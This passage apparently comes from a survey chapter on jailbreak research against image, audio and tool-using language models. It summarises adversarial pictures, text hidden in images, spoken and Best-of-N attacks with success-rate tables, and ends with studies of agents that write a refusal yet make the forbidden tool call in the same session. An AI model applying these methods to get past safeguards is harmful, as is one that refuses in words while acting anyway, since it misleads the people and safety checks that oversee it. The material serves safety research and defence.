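The pictures proved that some inputs could defeat the models' training. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search program would find text that did the same. Zou and colleagues published such a program later in 2023, so images had an advantage at the time partly because text attacks were still weak.

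The other June study, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a single picture could weaken a model's refusals in general. The researchers tuned a picture to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce a small set of hateful sentences, then combined it with 40 other harmful requests. They collected ten answers to each request and checked them by hand. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

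| What accompanied the request | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Subtly altered picture | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Freely altered picture | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Tuned text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The picture increased harmful answers even on subjects not covered by the sentences used to optimize it. Fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples has a similar effect, but the picture did not change the model's weights.

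MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack because it already gave harmful answers to between a fifth and a half of the requests when they were paired with a harmless picture. The researchers therefore also attacked a version of LLaVA, another open model, built on a Llama 2 model with stronger safety training. In a separate test with prompts likely to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic answers rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

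Tuning the text took about 12 times as much computation as tuning a picture, and it usually worked less well. Qi and colleagues cautioned that better methods for searching text might narrow the gap.

### Why these pictures rarely work on other models

An attacker cannot calculate how each pixel affects GPT-4 or Claude without the weights, but can try tuning a picture on an open model and then using it on a closed one, as Zou and colleagues did with text. Qi and colleagues reported that pictures tuned on one of their three open models had some effect on the others, but much less than pictures tuned on the target itself. On LLaVA, pictures tuned on the other two models raised the share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 17.9% in one case and 20.6% in the other.

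Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether pictures tuned to jailbreak one model also work on others, using more than 40 open models. Every tuned picture jailbroke the model it was tuned on but had little or no effect on almost all the others. It made no difference whether two models shared an image encoder or an underlying language model. A picture tuned on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

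The attack transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. When the researchers started several models from identical weights and gave some of them extra training data, a picture tuned on one partly worked on the others. The picture raised their score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was tuned on. Further training weakened the effect. But tuning a picture on eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as attacking the target directly.

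Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the huge number of possible pictures may explain why the attacks succeed on the attacked model but fail on others. With so many pictures to choose from, a program can find one that exploits peculiarities of one model, or of eight, without finding a weakness that other models share. Attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one, which supports this explanation.

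Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose a model gives an input x the score w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of x and w is a list of weights. A second model can give every input the same score while using a rotated version of that representation. A change to the input then affects both scores equally. But a change δ made directly to the representation can affect them differently, because it adds w·δ to the first score and w·(Qδ) to the second, where Q is the rotation.

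If δ is the most effective change for the first model and the rotation is random, the average size of δ's effect on the second model is about √(2/πH) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a language model much as δ does, whereas text is an ordinary input. In their tests, text tuned on pairs of vision-language models had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 other models. Pictures transferred only when the models' internal representations were very similar.

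These results suggest that keeping a model's weights secret protects it better against altered images than against tuned text. A product built on a model with published weights gets less of this protection, because an attacker can tune images on the original model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable attacks does not show that none exist.

Later attacks have transferred better. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tuned a picture on one open model and tried it on others. On one set of requests, the attack raised the average success rate on five open models from 6.0% to 52.2%. Part of that gain came from rewording the requests. On four of these models, the reworded requests succeeded 25.5% of the time without the picture and 57.6% with it.

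The attack had a smaller effect on three small commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. On average, requests succeeded 32.3% of the time with the attack and 20.0% without it. The researchers had left out the most harmful requests. With an older altered-image attack, the success rate was 11.5%, lower than with no attack. Cui and colleagues also found that their images generally transferred less well to larger models.

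*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports a similar improvement against full-sized commercial models from 2024. Pictures tuned on an open model succeeded 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, while an older method's success rates were between 5.9% and 11.6%. The rates varied with the test requests, ranging from 11.4% to 58.7% on Gemini.

Making a closed model misdescribe a picture is easier than jailbreaking it. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Misdescription is likely easier because the attacker only has to mislead the image encoder. Encoders can inherit the weaknesses of the image-recognition networks they come from, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026).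 A jailbreak also has to make the language model write something it would otherwise refuse, so a high success rate for misleading descriptions is poor evidence about jailbreaks.

### Putting the request in the picture

Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether they worked better as images, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). It also replaced some of the words in its existing tests on subjects such as self-harm and violence with pictures. An early version of the model complied with a screenshot jailbreak that the launch version refused. With extra safety training and a separate refusal system, GPT-4V refused every request in a set of screenshots made from an existing text test.

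That 100% was OpenAI's own target, and it shows only that the safeguards could handle direct requests in a familiar form. Within weeks of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison described a form of prompt injection in which text in a picture made GPT-4V ignore the user's question. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* gave other examples that worked despite OpenAI's precautions.

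Much of the research now concerns attacks that need no access to the model's weights. Jain and colleagues compiled detailed results from 65 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on models that handle more than text, 58 of which involved images or video. Of the 65 studies, 36 assumed that the attacker could not see inside the model, and 16 assumed full access.

In October, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) compared several published attacks of this type in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, using the same 313 harmful requests on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three small open models. The table gives attack success rates, with the lowest and highest results for the open models.

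| How the image carried the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain written text | 0% | 1% | 13% to 73% |
| Disguised text, two versions | 81% and 83% | 2% and 0% | 39% to 96% |
| Parts of the request among unrelated pictures | 28% | 32% | 29% to 84% |
| An invented scene as context | 26% | 3% | 24% to 67% |

The study also tested the requests without the attack, which showed that the images made a difference. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the requests when they came as ordinary text, none when a harmless, unrelated picture accompanied them, and 28.4% when the attack scattered parts of the request among other pictures. The results were similar for most other models, so simply adding a picture does not usually weaken refusals.

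Requests written plainly in an image almost never worked on the two commercial models. This is consistent with developers having trained their models on screenshots, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V. Disguised requests worked very well on GPT-4o, but Chen and colleagues did not test how much of that success came from the disguise and how much from the image. It is also unclear from the results whether Claude itself refused the disguised requests or a filter blocked them first.

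No single attack worked best on every model. Claude resisted disguised text almost completely but was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o to a scattered request. A developer who tests a model against only one of these attacks could therefore badly misjudge how safe it is.

Chen and colleagues also tested what makes an attack image effective. Earlier studies had proposed that a crowded image distracts the model, or that a relevant scene makes the request seem natural. The number of different distracting pictures, whether one, three or nine, had no detectable effect. On one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing scenes related to the request with scenes made for other requests lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The researchers found no significant effect on the other four models.

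Layout details that neither theory covers may matter more. On another open model, two renderings of essentially the same attack had success rates 19 percentage points apart. A second judge's rates differed from the first's by up to 18 points, so comparisons within one model are more reliable than the exact percentages in the table.

The study does not include the newest models, as GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) found the same general weakness in later models, whose image safety was strong on standard tests but substantially worse under deliberate attack.

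### Safety training on images

Developers often fine-tune a language model when they give it the ability to read images, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that this can unintentionally remove some of its safety training, including its training to refuse requests. Customers can cause the same kind of accidental damage when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Text-only safety tests run before the developer adds image input will not detect the damage from adding it.

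One remedy is to include images in safety training. VLGuard, a 2024 method described by Chen and colleagues, fine-tunes a vision-language model on a filtered safety dataset. OpenAI also added safety examples to GPT-4V's training. Training can cover plain screenshots fairly easily because developers can convert their existing text examples into images. Split requests are harder to cover because the same picture may be harmless with one question and harmful with another. Another method, AdaShield, leaves the model unchanged and puts safety instructions before the user's request.

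The equivalent for altered images would be to train the model on adversarial examples. Qi and colleagues considered that this would take too much computation for large language models. They also noted that existing methods assume small changes to the picture, while a jailbreaker can change it as much as they like.

Qi and colleagues tested a defence that needs less computation. It cleans each picture before the model sees it by adding random noise and having an image generator restore a natural-looking version. With a freely altered picture, this cut the share of answers that were toxic from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, about the same as with a harmless picture. It was less reliable against the subtlest alterations, where the share fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on the amount of noise. They warned that an adaptive attack might defeat the defence. Cleaning would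 also do little against requests written in the picture if the text stayed readable.

### Filters for pictures

Providers can check uploaded images with a safety classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision)* system card describes one that detected sexually explicit uploads, alongside the company's existing text filters. Filters that check text and images separately cannot detect a request that is harmful only when the two are combined. The card lists combinations of harmless text and harmless images among the new risks that OpenAI had to address.

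Newer filters can consider the picture and the words together. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, for instance, classifies the safety of both requests and answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card, from September 2026, describes a model that reasons about the user's intent. The model checks all the text and images that go into the image generator, as well as the finished picture, and blocks anything that violates the company's policies. Anthropic's exchange classifier takes a similar approach to text.

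Simple statistical checks are unlikely to be enough to detect attack images. Chen and colleagues tested whether a filter could recognise the parts of an attack image by how much visual detail they contained or how well they compressed. Neither measure reliably distinguished these parts from ordinary photographs, so a strict filter would block many harmless pictures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to forbidden requests that combined text and images. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but they are limited because the tests used a set of forbidden requests, not adaptive attacks. The card also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, but gives no separate result for images.

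### What refusals cost users

Some of the clearest drawbacks of refusal safeguards involve pictures of people. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people in photographs, which it did more than 98% of the time in the company's tests. The model also refused questions that nobody could properly answer from a picture, such as what job a woman in a photograph had. OpenAI called this a conservative approach and hoped to allow more low-risk questions about people later.

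The restrictions particularly affected blind users. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, tested GPT-4V as a way to describe photographs from their phones. By September 2023 it had 16,000 testers, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what they, their friends or their relatives looked like. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that would let the service describe people's faces without naming them.

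## Speech and audio inputs

In the older of two designs for voice assistants, speech-recognition software turns the recording into text and a language model answers it. The model's refusal training and the provider's text filters work as they do in chat, with the same weaknesses. Transcription leaves out tone of voice and background sound, and it slows the reply.

Newer models take in sound directly. An audio encoder converts the recording into embeddings in the same form as text embeddings, much as an image encoder does with a picture. This produces no transcript, so a text filter has nothing to check unless the provider transcribes the recording separately.

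### What OpenAI changed before launching voice

GPT-4o takes in sound directly and replies to speech in about a third of a second on average. In May 2024, Shen and colleagues published spoken jailbreaks for it that put harmful requests inside short stories. OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) in August, while the new voice mode was in a limited trial.

More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had tried versions of the model from March to June. OpenAI used a synthetic voice to turn its existing text safety tests into speech. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time when the requests were typed and 93% when they were spoken, so refusals learned in text had largely carried over to speech. OpenAI also transcribed both sides of the conversation, ran its existing moderation model on the transcripts and blocked replies when it found harmful language.

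Some changes dealt with risks that text chat does not have. In testing, the model had occasionally imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI restricted it to preset voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the model's voice departs from the preset. OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices, which raised the rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%.

The comparison between text and speech used clear, synthetic speech, and OpenAI acknowledges in the card that such tests may miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. It had "anecdotal evidence" that poor recordings, noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe, but gave no figures.

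### Trying thousands of times

In December 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues published *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which tested whether a model would eventually comply with a harmful request if a program sent it repeatedly. The program made small random changes each time, keeping the request understandable, and stopped when the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached its limit. The table shows the share of 159 requests that eventually succeeded.

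| Model | Typed, up to 10,000 tries | In an image, up to 7,200 tries | Spoken, up to 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | No audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Speech was the weakest channel for Gemini but not for GPT-4o. The method therefore does not depend on a flaw peculiar to sound.

Success rose predictably with the number of tries. The share of requests S that had succeeded after N tries roughly followed −log S = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model. For example, if 10% of requests succeed within ten tries and b is 0.3, the formula gives 32% after a hundred tries, 56% after a thousand and 75% after ten thousand. Using only the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues forecast the final success rate for speech with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

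The curve rises slowly because requests differ in difficulty, and the hard ones may need thousands of tries. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, the curve would rise much faster. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact formula and argues that a different spread of difficulty fits better. The choice of formula affects predictions far beyond the data, such as the suggestion by Hughes and colleagues that the method may eventually work on any request.

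A low success rate on single attempts is therefore weak evidence of safety. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none of the 159 plain typed requests on the first try, but that result is compatible with a true compliance rate of almost 2%, and even a much lower rate can produce successes over thousands of tries. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. On GPT-4o, a hundred typed tries per request cost $9 in total and succeeded on half the requests.

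The successful recordings worked mostly by luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, the recordings succeeded only 15% of the time on average, so a shared recording is not a reliable jailbreak. A provider can also easily notice thousands of near-identical requests from one account, and slow or suspend it.

Repeated tries also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would almost certainly report a success within 7,200 tries, even if every answer was harmless. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged answers by hand for this reason, though they counted any relevant information as a success, even if incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from open text models for each unaltered request. A judge that looked for refusal phrases reported 100% success, while a stricter judge reported 50%.

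### Simple changes to recordings

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, October 2025) reported that simple changes to images and recordings bypassed the safeguards of models with almost perfect safety in text. The researchers, who all worked at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, wrote or collected 1,900 prompts in three categories: general harm, such as crime and hate speech; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the sexual exploitation of children. They used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers.

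In tests, image attacks succeeded on up to 89% of weapons prompts with two versions of Meta's Llama 4, but on no more than 24% with GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, a Chinese model.

The audio tests used an audio version of GPT-4o, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a synthetic voice read out the weapons prompts with no other changes, 25% succeeded on GPT-4o and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. After one simple change to the recordings, 74% succeeded on GPT-4o and 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a different change, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 63.3% of the child-exploitation prompts. Most attacks succeeded on less than 10% of general-harm prompts.

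The rise from 25% to 74% is the study's best evidence that altering the sound of a request can greatly weaken refusals, because the model, the requests and the judge stayed the same.

The evidence for the claimed gap between text and audio is weaker. Kumar and colleagues write that GPT-4o went from 0% in text to 74% in audio "for identical content", but the two figures come from different versions of GPT-4o. They give no results for typed requests to any of the audio models, so the study can't show how much of the failure was due to sound.

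Kumar and colleagues make other claims that their data don't support. They say that one image attack and one audio attack succeeded on more than 70% of weapons prompts "across all models", but their own figures for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V contradict this. They also call Llama 4 robust to audio attacks, although they never tested it on audio. The 63.3% figure comes from 19 of 30 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 78%.

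The weapons prompts may have succeeded more often than the general-harm prompts partly because they were better disguised. The software that generated the weapons prompts sometimes framed them as fiction or role-play, while the general-harm prompts came from existing tests. The results show a serious weakness in three audio models from 2024 and 2025, but they do not establish that safeguards generally fail when requests are not made in text.

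### Reading text jailbreaks aloud

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, tested whether attackers need special audio methods. They had a synthetic voice read out three kinds of text jailbreak and sent the recordings to five models that take in sound directly. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores (from 0 to 1) for all five models and for InteractiveOmni, the model where speech weakened the jailbreaks most.

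| Request | Typed, all five | Spoken, all five | Typed, InteractiveOmni | Spoken, InteractiveOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Automatically discovered strategies | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Jailbreak that relies on formatting | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Four attacks designed for audio averaged between 0.23 and 0.62, so reading a good text jailbreak aloud often worked at least as well. The short-story attack from May 2024 scored 0.06 on a version of GPT-4o from June 2025, barely more than a plain request spoken aloud.

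The comparison somewhat favours the text jailbreaks. Two of them used up to 20 rounds of refinement per request, while the short-story attack used three fixed recordings and another audio attack used ten.

In the study's title, "alignment" means how closely a model's internal states for speech match those for text. Developers want a close match because it lets a model apply what it learned from text to speech. The "curse" is that a close match also gives a text jailbreak nearly the same effect when someone says it aloud.

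Chen and colleagues support this with a mathematical bound. Let δ be the KL divergence between the distributions of the model's internal states for a set of spoken requests and for the same requests in text. Each state gives some probability of a harmful answer. The average probability for speech differs from the average for text by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of states. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(δ/2).

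For the persuasive jailbreak on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model, the researchers estimated δ at 0.02. At that value, speech could change the probability of a harmful answer by at most 10 percentage points, and the score fell from 0.84 to 0.75. On InteractiveOmni, δ was 3.40, which puts the bound above 1, too high to limit the change in probability. The score there fell from 0.83 to 0.35.

The pattern fits the theory, but the estimates of δ are less certain than the bound. Chen and colleagues compressed the internal states to 15 dimensions before comparing them, which can hide differences but not create them, so the true values of δ may be larger. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) also found that a model's internal states for speech and text can be close in its middle layers while its answers to reasoning questions differ between the two.

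### Two explanations and their remedies

The same bound applies to refusals. If a model reliably refuses a typed request and its internal states for speech are close enough to those for text, it should also refuse the spoken version. The low scores for plain spoken requests fit this prediction, as do OpenAI's results for GPT-4o.

A different explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which audio attacks work because safety training covered text but not speech. This is plausible for some models. *RedVox* (2026) surveys speech models and lists several, including Kimi-Audio and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose developers report no safety alignment.

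*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) provides the best evidence for a weakness specific to sound. It varied how a speaker delivered a request but kept the words the same, so the wording cannot explain the differences in success rate. On GPT-4o, the altered delivery succeeded in 15 of 95 cases (16%), compared with about 2% for control recordings. The attack also worked with human speakers and, less often, when the researchers played recordings aloud instead of sending the files directly.

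If missing training is the problem, developers should add harmful requests in many voices, moods and recording conditions to their safety training. The alignment curse predicts that this would do little against a jailbreak that also works when typed. Developers would have to fix that weakness in text, and the fix should then carry over to speech. Bringing speech and text closer together inside the model would help with the missing training but would also make text jailbreaks more effective in speech.

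If an attacker changes only how an openly harmful request is spoken, a text filter on the transcript can catch it as long as the transcription is accurate. But a text jailbreak that already gets past the filter will probably also get past it when read aloud and transcribed. *AEGIS* (2026) instead looks for signs of an attack in the audio model's internal signals.

Both explanations are probably right about different attacks, and their importance varies between models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) trained models on the same harmless material, either as recordings or as text. On Audio Flamingo 3, whose internal representations of speech and text are far apart, training on a quarter of the recordings raised the jailbreak rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on their transcripts lowered it to 2.1%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, whose representations are closer, training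 on text usually weakened safety more than training on recordings. A developer can tell which explanation applies by typing out the words of a successful spoken attack. If the model refuses the typed version, the weakness is in how it handles sound.

### Voice models in 2026

*VoxSafeBench* (April 2026) was more reassuring than *Beyond Text*. It found that moving harmful requests from text to audio did not substantially weaken safety. Gemini models refused more often in audio than in text, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of requests in clean recordings. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were the most effective, and in text they pushed the refusal rate below 15% for most models. They were less effective in audio, where the models more often gave short refusals. But even the strongest model leaked private information far more often in audio than in text.

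The two studies are compatible because the highest rates in *Beyond Text* came from altered recordings. Together with the study of delivery, they suggest that leading models now refuse most plain spoken requests but are still vulnerable to deliberate changes in how a request sounds.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-Live-1, a voice model that can pass difficult work to the company's other models. OpenAI designed the model's safeguards to match those for text and added some for voice. The system checks what the user and the model say in real time, and it can steer or interrupt a reply or play a spoken safety message.

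OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Version 1.1 followed in November, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (凤凰网科技, 2026). GPT-Live-1 can listen and speak at the same time, so the interruptions that seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards in 2024 are now an ordinary part of conversation.

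## Tool use: refusing in words and acting anyway

In June 2023 OpenAI let developers connect GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to their own software. A developer sends the model a list of tools, describing what each one does and what information it needs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and supplies that information in a fixed format. The developer's program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model answers the user or makes another call.

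One reply can contain both ordinary text and a tool call, and the program that runs the call normally ignores the text. Suppose an office assistant can edit the staff calendar, and a user asks it to cancel all of Rosa's meetings to make her look unreliable. The assistant writes, "I'm sorry, but I can't help you undermine a colleague," but in the same reply it calls cancel_meetings with Rosa's name and this week's dates. The program then cancels the meetings despite the refusal. A safety test that scored only the text would count this reply as a safe refusal.

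Refusal training may not prevent this, because it mostly teaches a model what to write when someone asks for something harmful. If few training examples involve tools, the model may learn to apologise without learning to withhold the tool call. This resembles mismatched generalisation, except that the gap in safety training is in the kinds of output it covers rather than the kinds of input.

In these attacks, the attacker is the user, not an outsider who plants instructions in what an agent reads. Researchers have measured two kinds of failure. A model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it has tools, or it may say it refuses but carry out the request anyway in the same session, as the calendar assistant did.

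### Browser agents and AgentHarm

Pelrine and colleagues, who also attacked GPT-4's fine-tuning service, reported in December 2023 that tool calling could make jailbreaks easier. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, October 2024) made the first large comparison between browser agents and chat, using a test called BrowserART. It contains 100 harmful tasks, each in a chat version and a browser version. For example, a user asks a chatbot for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number, or asks a browser agent to write that email to a named address. The researchers built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tasks could not affect real people.

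In the conference paper *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent, without any jailbreak. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted 11% and 10%. When people reworded the requests that an agent had refused, the share attempted rose to 98% for GPT-4o and 40% for Claude 3 Opus.

Some agents apologised and refused a request, then acted on it anyway. One agent built on OpenAI's o1-mini refused three times to create an account with false details, then started filling in a fake name. Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training may have rewarded the apology itself, so the model learned to apologise without learning to stop carrying out the request.

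Kumar and colleagues also tried to find out why the browser agents were less safe. Giving the models tools without a browser hardly changed their behaviour, which suggested that developers had already done some safety training with tools. Putting a long web page before the request made a difference only for Gemini. They therefore suspected that refusal training had left out the combination of long inputs, past actions and tool calls that agents handle.

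The same month, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could finish harmful tasks, not only start them. Its 110 basic tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, such as fraud and harassment, and each requires two to eight imitation tools. Most of the score depends on fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent a message to the right address, so an agent that agrees to help but does the job badly gets little credit.

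Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests and scored 82.2%. GPT-4o refused about half and scored 48.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. A slightly modified chat jailbreak raised Claude's score to 68.7%. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82.0% on similar harmless tasks. The jailbreak therefore left the agent's abilities intact, whereas jailbreaks that disguise text in chat often make answers worse.

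Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some tasks so that a chatbot could answer them without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions. The gap was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 95.5% and 88.6%, but the jailbreak widened it by lowering those rates to 72.7% and 29.5%. With the jailbreak, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused more often as an agent than as a chatbot.

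### Requests refused in chat

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They put each request in three forms: a chat message without tools, a message with tools available, and a message that pressured the model to comply, also with tools available. Software checked every tool call against 20 rules, which forbade actions such as bypassing a required approval or sending private data to an unapproved recipient.

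The main measure is the share of the harmful requests a model refused in chat that led to a forbidden call when the model had tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Forbidden call after a chat refusal, ordinary wording | The same, with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
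| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Command R refused at similar rates in chat, but with tools, Qwen's refusals were about five times as likely to fail as Command R's. Command R's figure was low because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. It also used tools on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

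The pressure mattered less than the change of setting, since most of the gap appeared even with ordinary wording. But some of the gap may come from other differences in wording, because the two versions with tools told the model which tool to use, while the chat version mentioned none.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, introduced these changes one at a time. They gave AgentHarm tasks to eight open models, starting with plain chat. They then added a system prompt that described the model as an agent, made the tools visible while telling the model to answer in prose, and finally told it to act.

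Describing the model as an agent had little consistent effect, but showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 96% with the agent prompt, 40% once the tools were visible and 10% when told to act. Gemma 4 12B refused 94%, 94%, 85% and 78% under the same four conditions. Across the models, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between chat and being told to act. Showing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of that fall, or 23% to 62% when the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to make tool calls.

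These results conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, who found in 2024 that tools alone made almost no difference. The earlier tests used mostly large commercial models, whose developers may have done more safety training with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues also scored the conditions differently, using a language model to judge the chat answers and counting tool calls in the others. They acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop.

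### Refusing and acting in the same session

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields, with tasks such as exporting patient records, and counted the sessions in which a model both refused in writing and made a forbidden tool call. GPT-5.2 showed the problem most strongly. When the system prompt encouraged it to use tools, it refused in writing in 266 sessions and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The corresponding figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, all six models sometimes refused and made a forbidden call in the same session, which happened in about 5% of sessions overall.

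Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored only the message that came after the last call. In some of these sessions, the model may have opened the records first and then declined to share them. That is less contradictory than refusing and then acting, but the model has still read confidential data. With a tool that deletes files or sends money, a refusal after the call would be too late to prevent the harm.

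In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a harmful request, the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could open it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. But opening a page does little harm by itself, so we cannot infer from this figure how often such models would refuse and then send a threatening message.

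Avoiding the tool does not make a model safe either. Mistral 7B called the tool on only 7.8% of the harmful requests but often answered from memory instead, and 67.2% of its responses to all the requests were harmful.

### Tools that only supply information

Some tools make a model's answers less safe without carrying out the harm themselves. Retrieval, which lets a model look things up before answering, is the most common. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues gave five models access to Wikipedia or web search. On both of their tests of harmful requests, every model refused less often with retrieval. On one test, Gemma 3 4B refused 88% of requests without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with web search. GPT-4o mini's rates were 75%, 68% and 57%. Retrieval also improved answers to ordinary factual questions, so developers have a good reason to add it.

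In tests of social bias, retrieval lowered several models' refusals to the level of "uncensored" models, versions altered to stop them refusing. In both tests of harmful requests, the models with retrieval still refused more often than their uncensored versions, although one did so by only one percentage point. Yu and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say that retrieval lowers refusals to the level of uncensored models.

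Image tools had a smaller but consistent effect. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 image-reading models on three sets of harmful requests, such as a picture of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. The models could zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture and run code. These tools raised the rate at which every model failed to refuse, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

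One possible cause is that tool results push the original request further back in the conversation, making it less prominent. The researchers tested this on requests that a model had refused without tools. When the model had tools, failures were close to zero if it made no calls and rose with each additional call. That pattern is weak evidence on its own, because refusing requires no further tool calls. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer lowered failures by 7.6% on average, which is better evidence.

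The content of the tool results seems to matter little. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the unchanged picture, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% with the real tool. Models using tools also tended to start by describing the picture, even when they then refused. The researchers suspect that reporting what the tools found distracts the models from the harm.

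### How much the gap varies

The lowest and highest results in each 2026 study differ greatly, and the studies measure different things.

| Study | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
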